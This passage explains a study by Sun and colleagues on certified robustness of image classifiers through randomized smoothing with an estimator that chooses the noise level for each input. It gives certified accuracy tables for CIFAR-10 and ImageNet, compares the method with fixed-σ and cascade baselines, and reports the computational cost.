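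The system bases its choice on whatever image it receives, so the guarantee covers the procedure as a user would run it. Either certificate could fail, so the permitted failure probability is split equally between them. The split barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 copies, an observed vote of 99% and σ = 1.

Sun and colleagues create the estimator's training labels by certifying every training image at each noise level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. Because a wrong choice of level greatly reduces the certified radius for some images but hardly affects it for others, they use soft labels, which weight each level in proportion to e raised to the power of its radius. For an image with radii 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a weight of 0.71. For one with radii 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets 0.36, slightly more than the others. They add the consistency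 penalty to keep the estimator's vote stable, then fine-tune the classifier on images with the chosen amounts of noise.

With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
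| Cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

On ImageNet, with 0.5 and 1 as the permitted levels, they were:

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
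| Cascade | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains for the dual system over the cascade of 15.6% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% at radius 1 on ImageNet, or six and seven percentage points. On ImageNet, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more images than the dual system at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 certifies more at radius 2, even though the fixed-σ classifiers had no fine-tuning. The dual system still covers the whole range of radii on its own with a moderate loss, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know how strong the attacker will be.

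Part of the loss is inherent in the design, because certifying a large R_σ requires the estimator to use noise at least as strong as the largest level it can choose. The estimator must therefore identify images that f recognises only at σ = 0.25 from copies with σ = 1 noise, a level at which the CIFAR-10 classifier is right less than half the time.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ. Training accounts for more of the computation on ImageNet, where certifying the training images alone took 128 graphics cards 42 hours.

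Sun and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise, but their argument that a locally constant σ gives a valid certificate doesn't depend on the noise distribution. A smoothed estimator could also choose λ for uniform noise, with both certificates in ℓ1. The choice of λ would matter even more than the choice of σ, because a uniform radius can never exceed λ.
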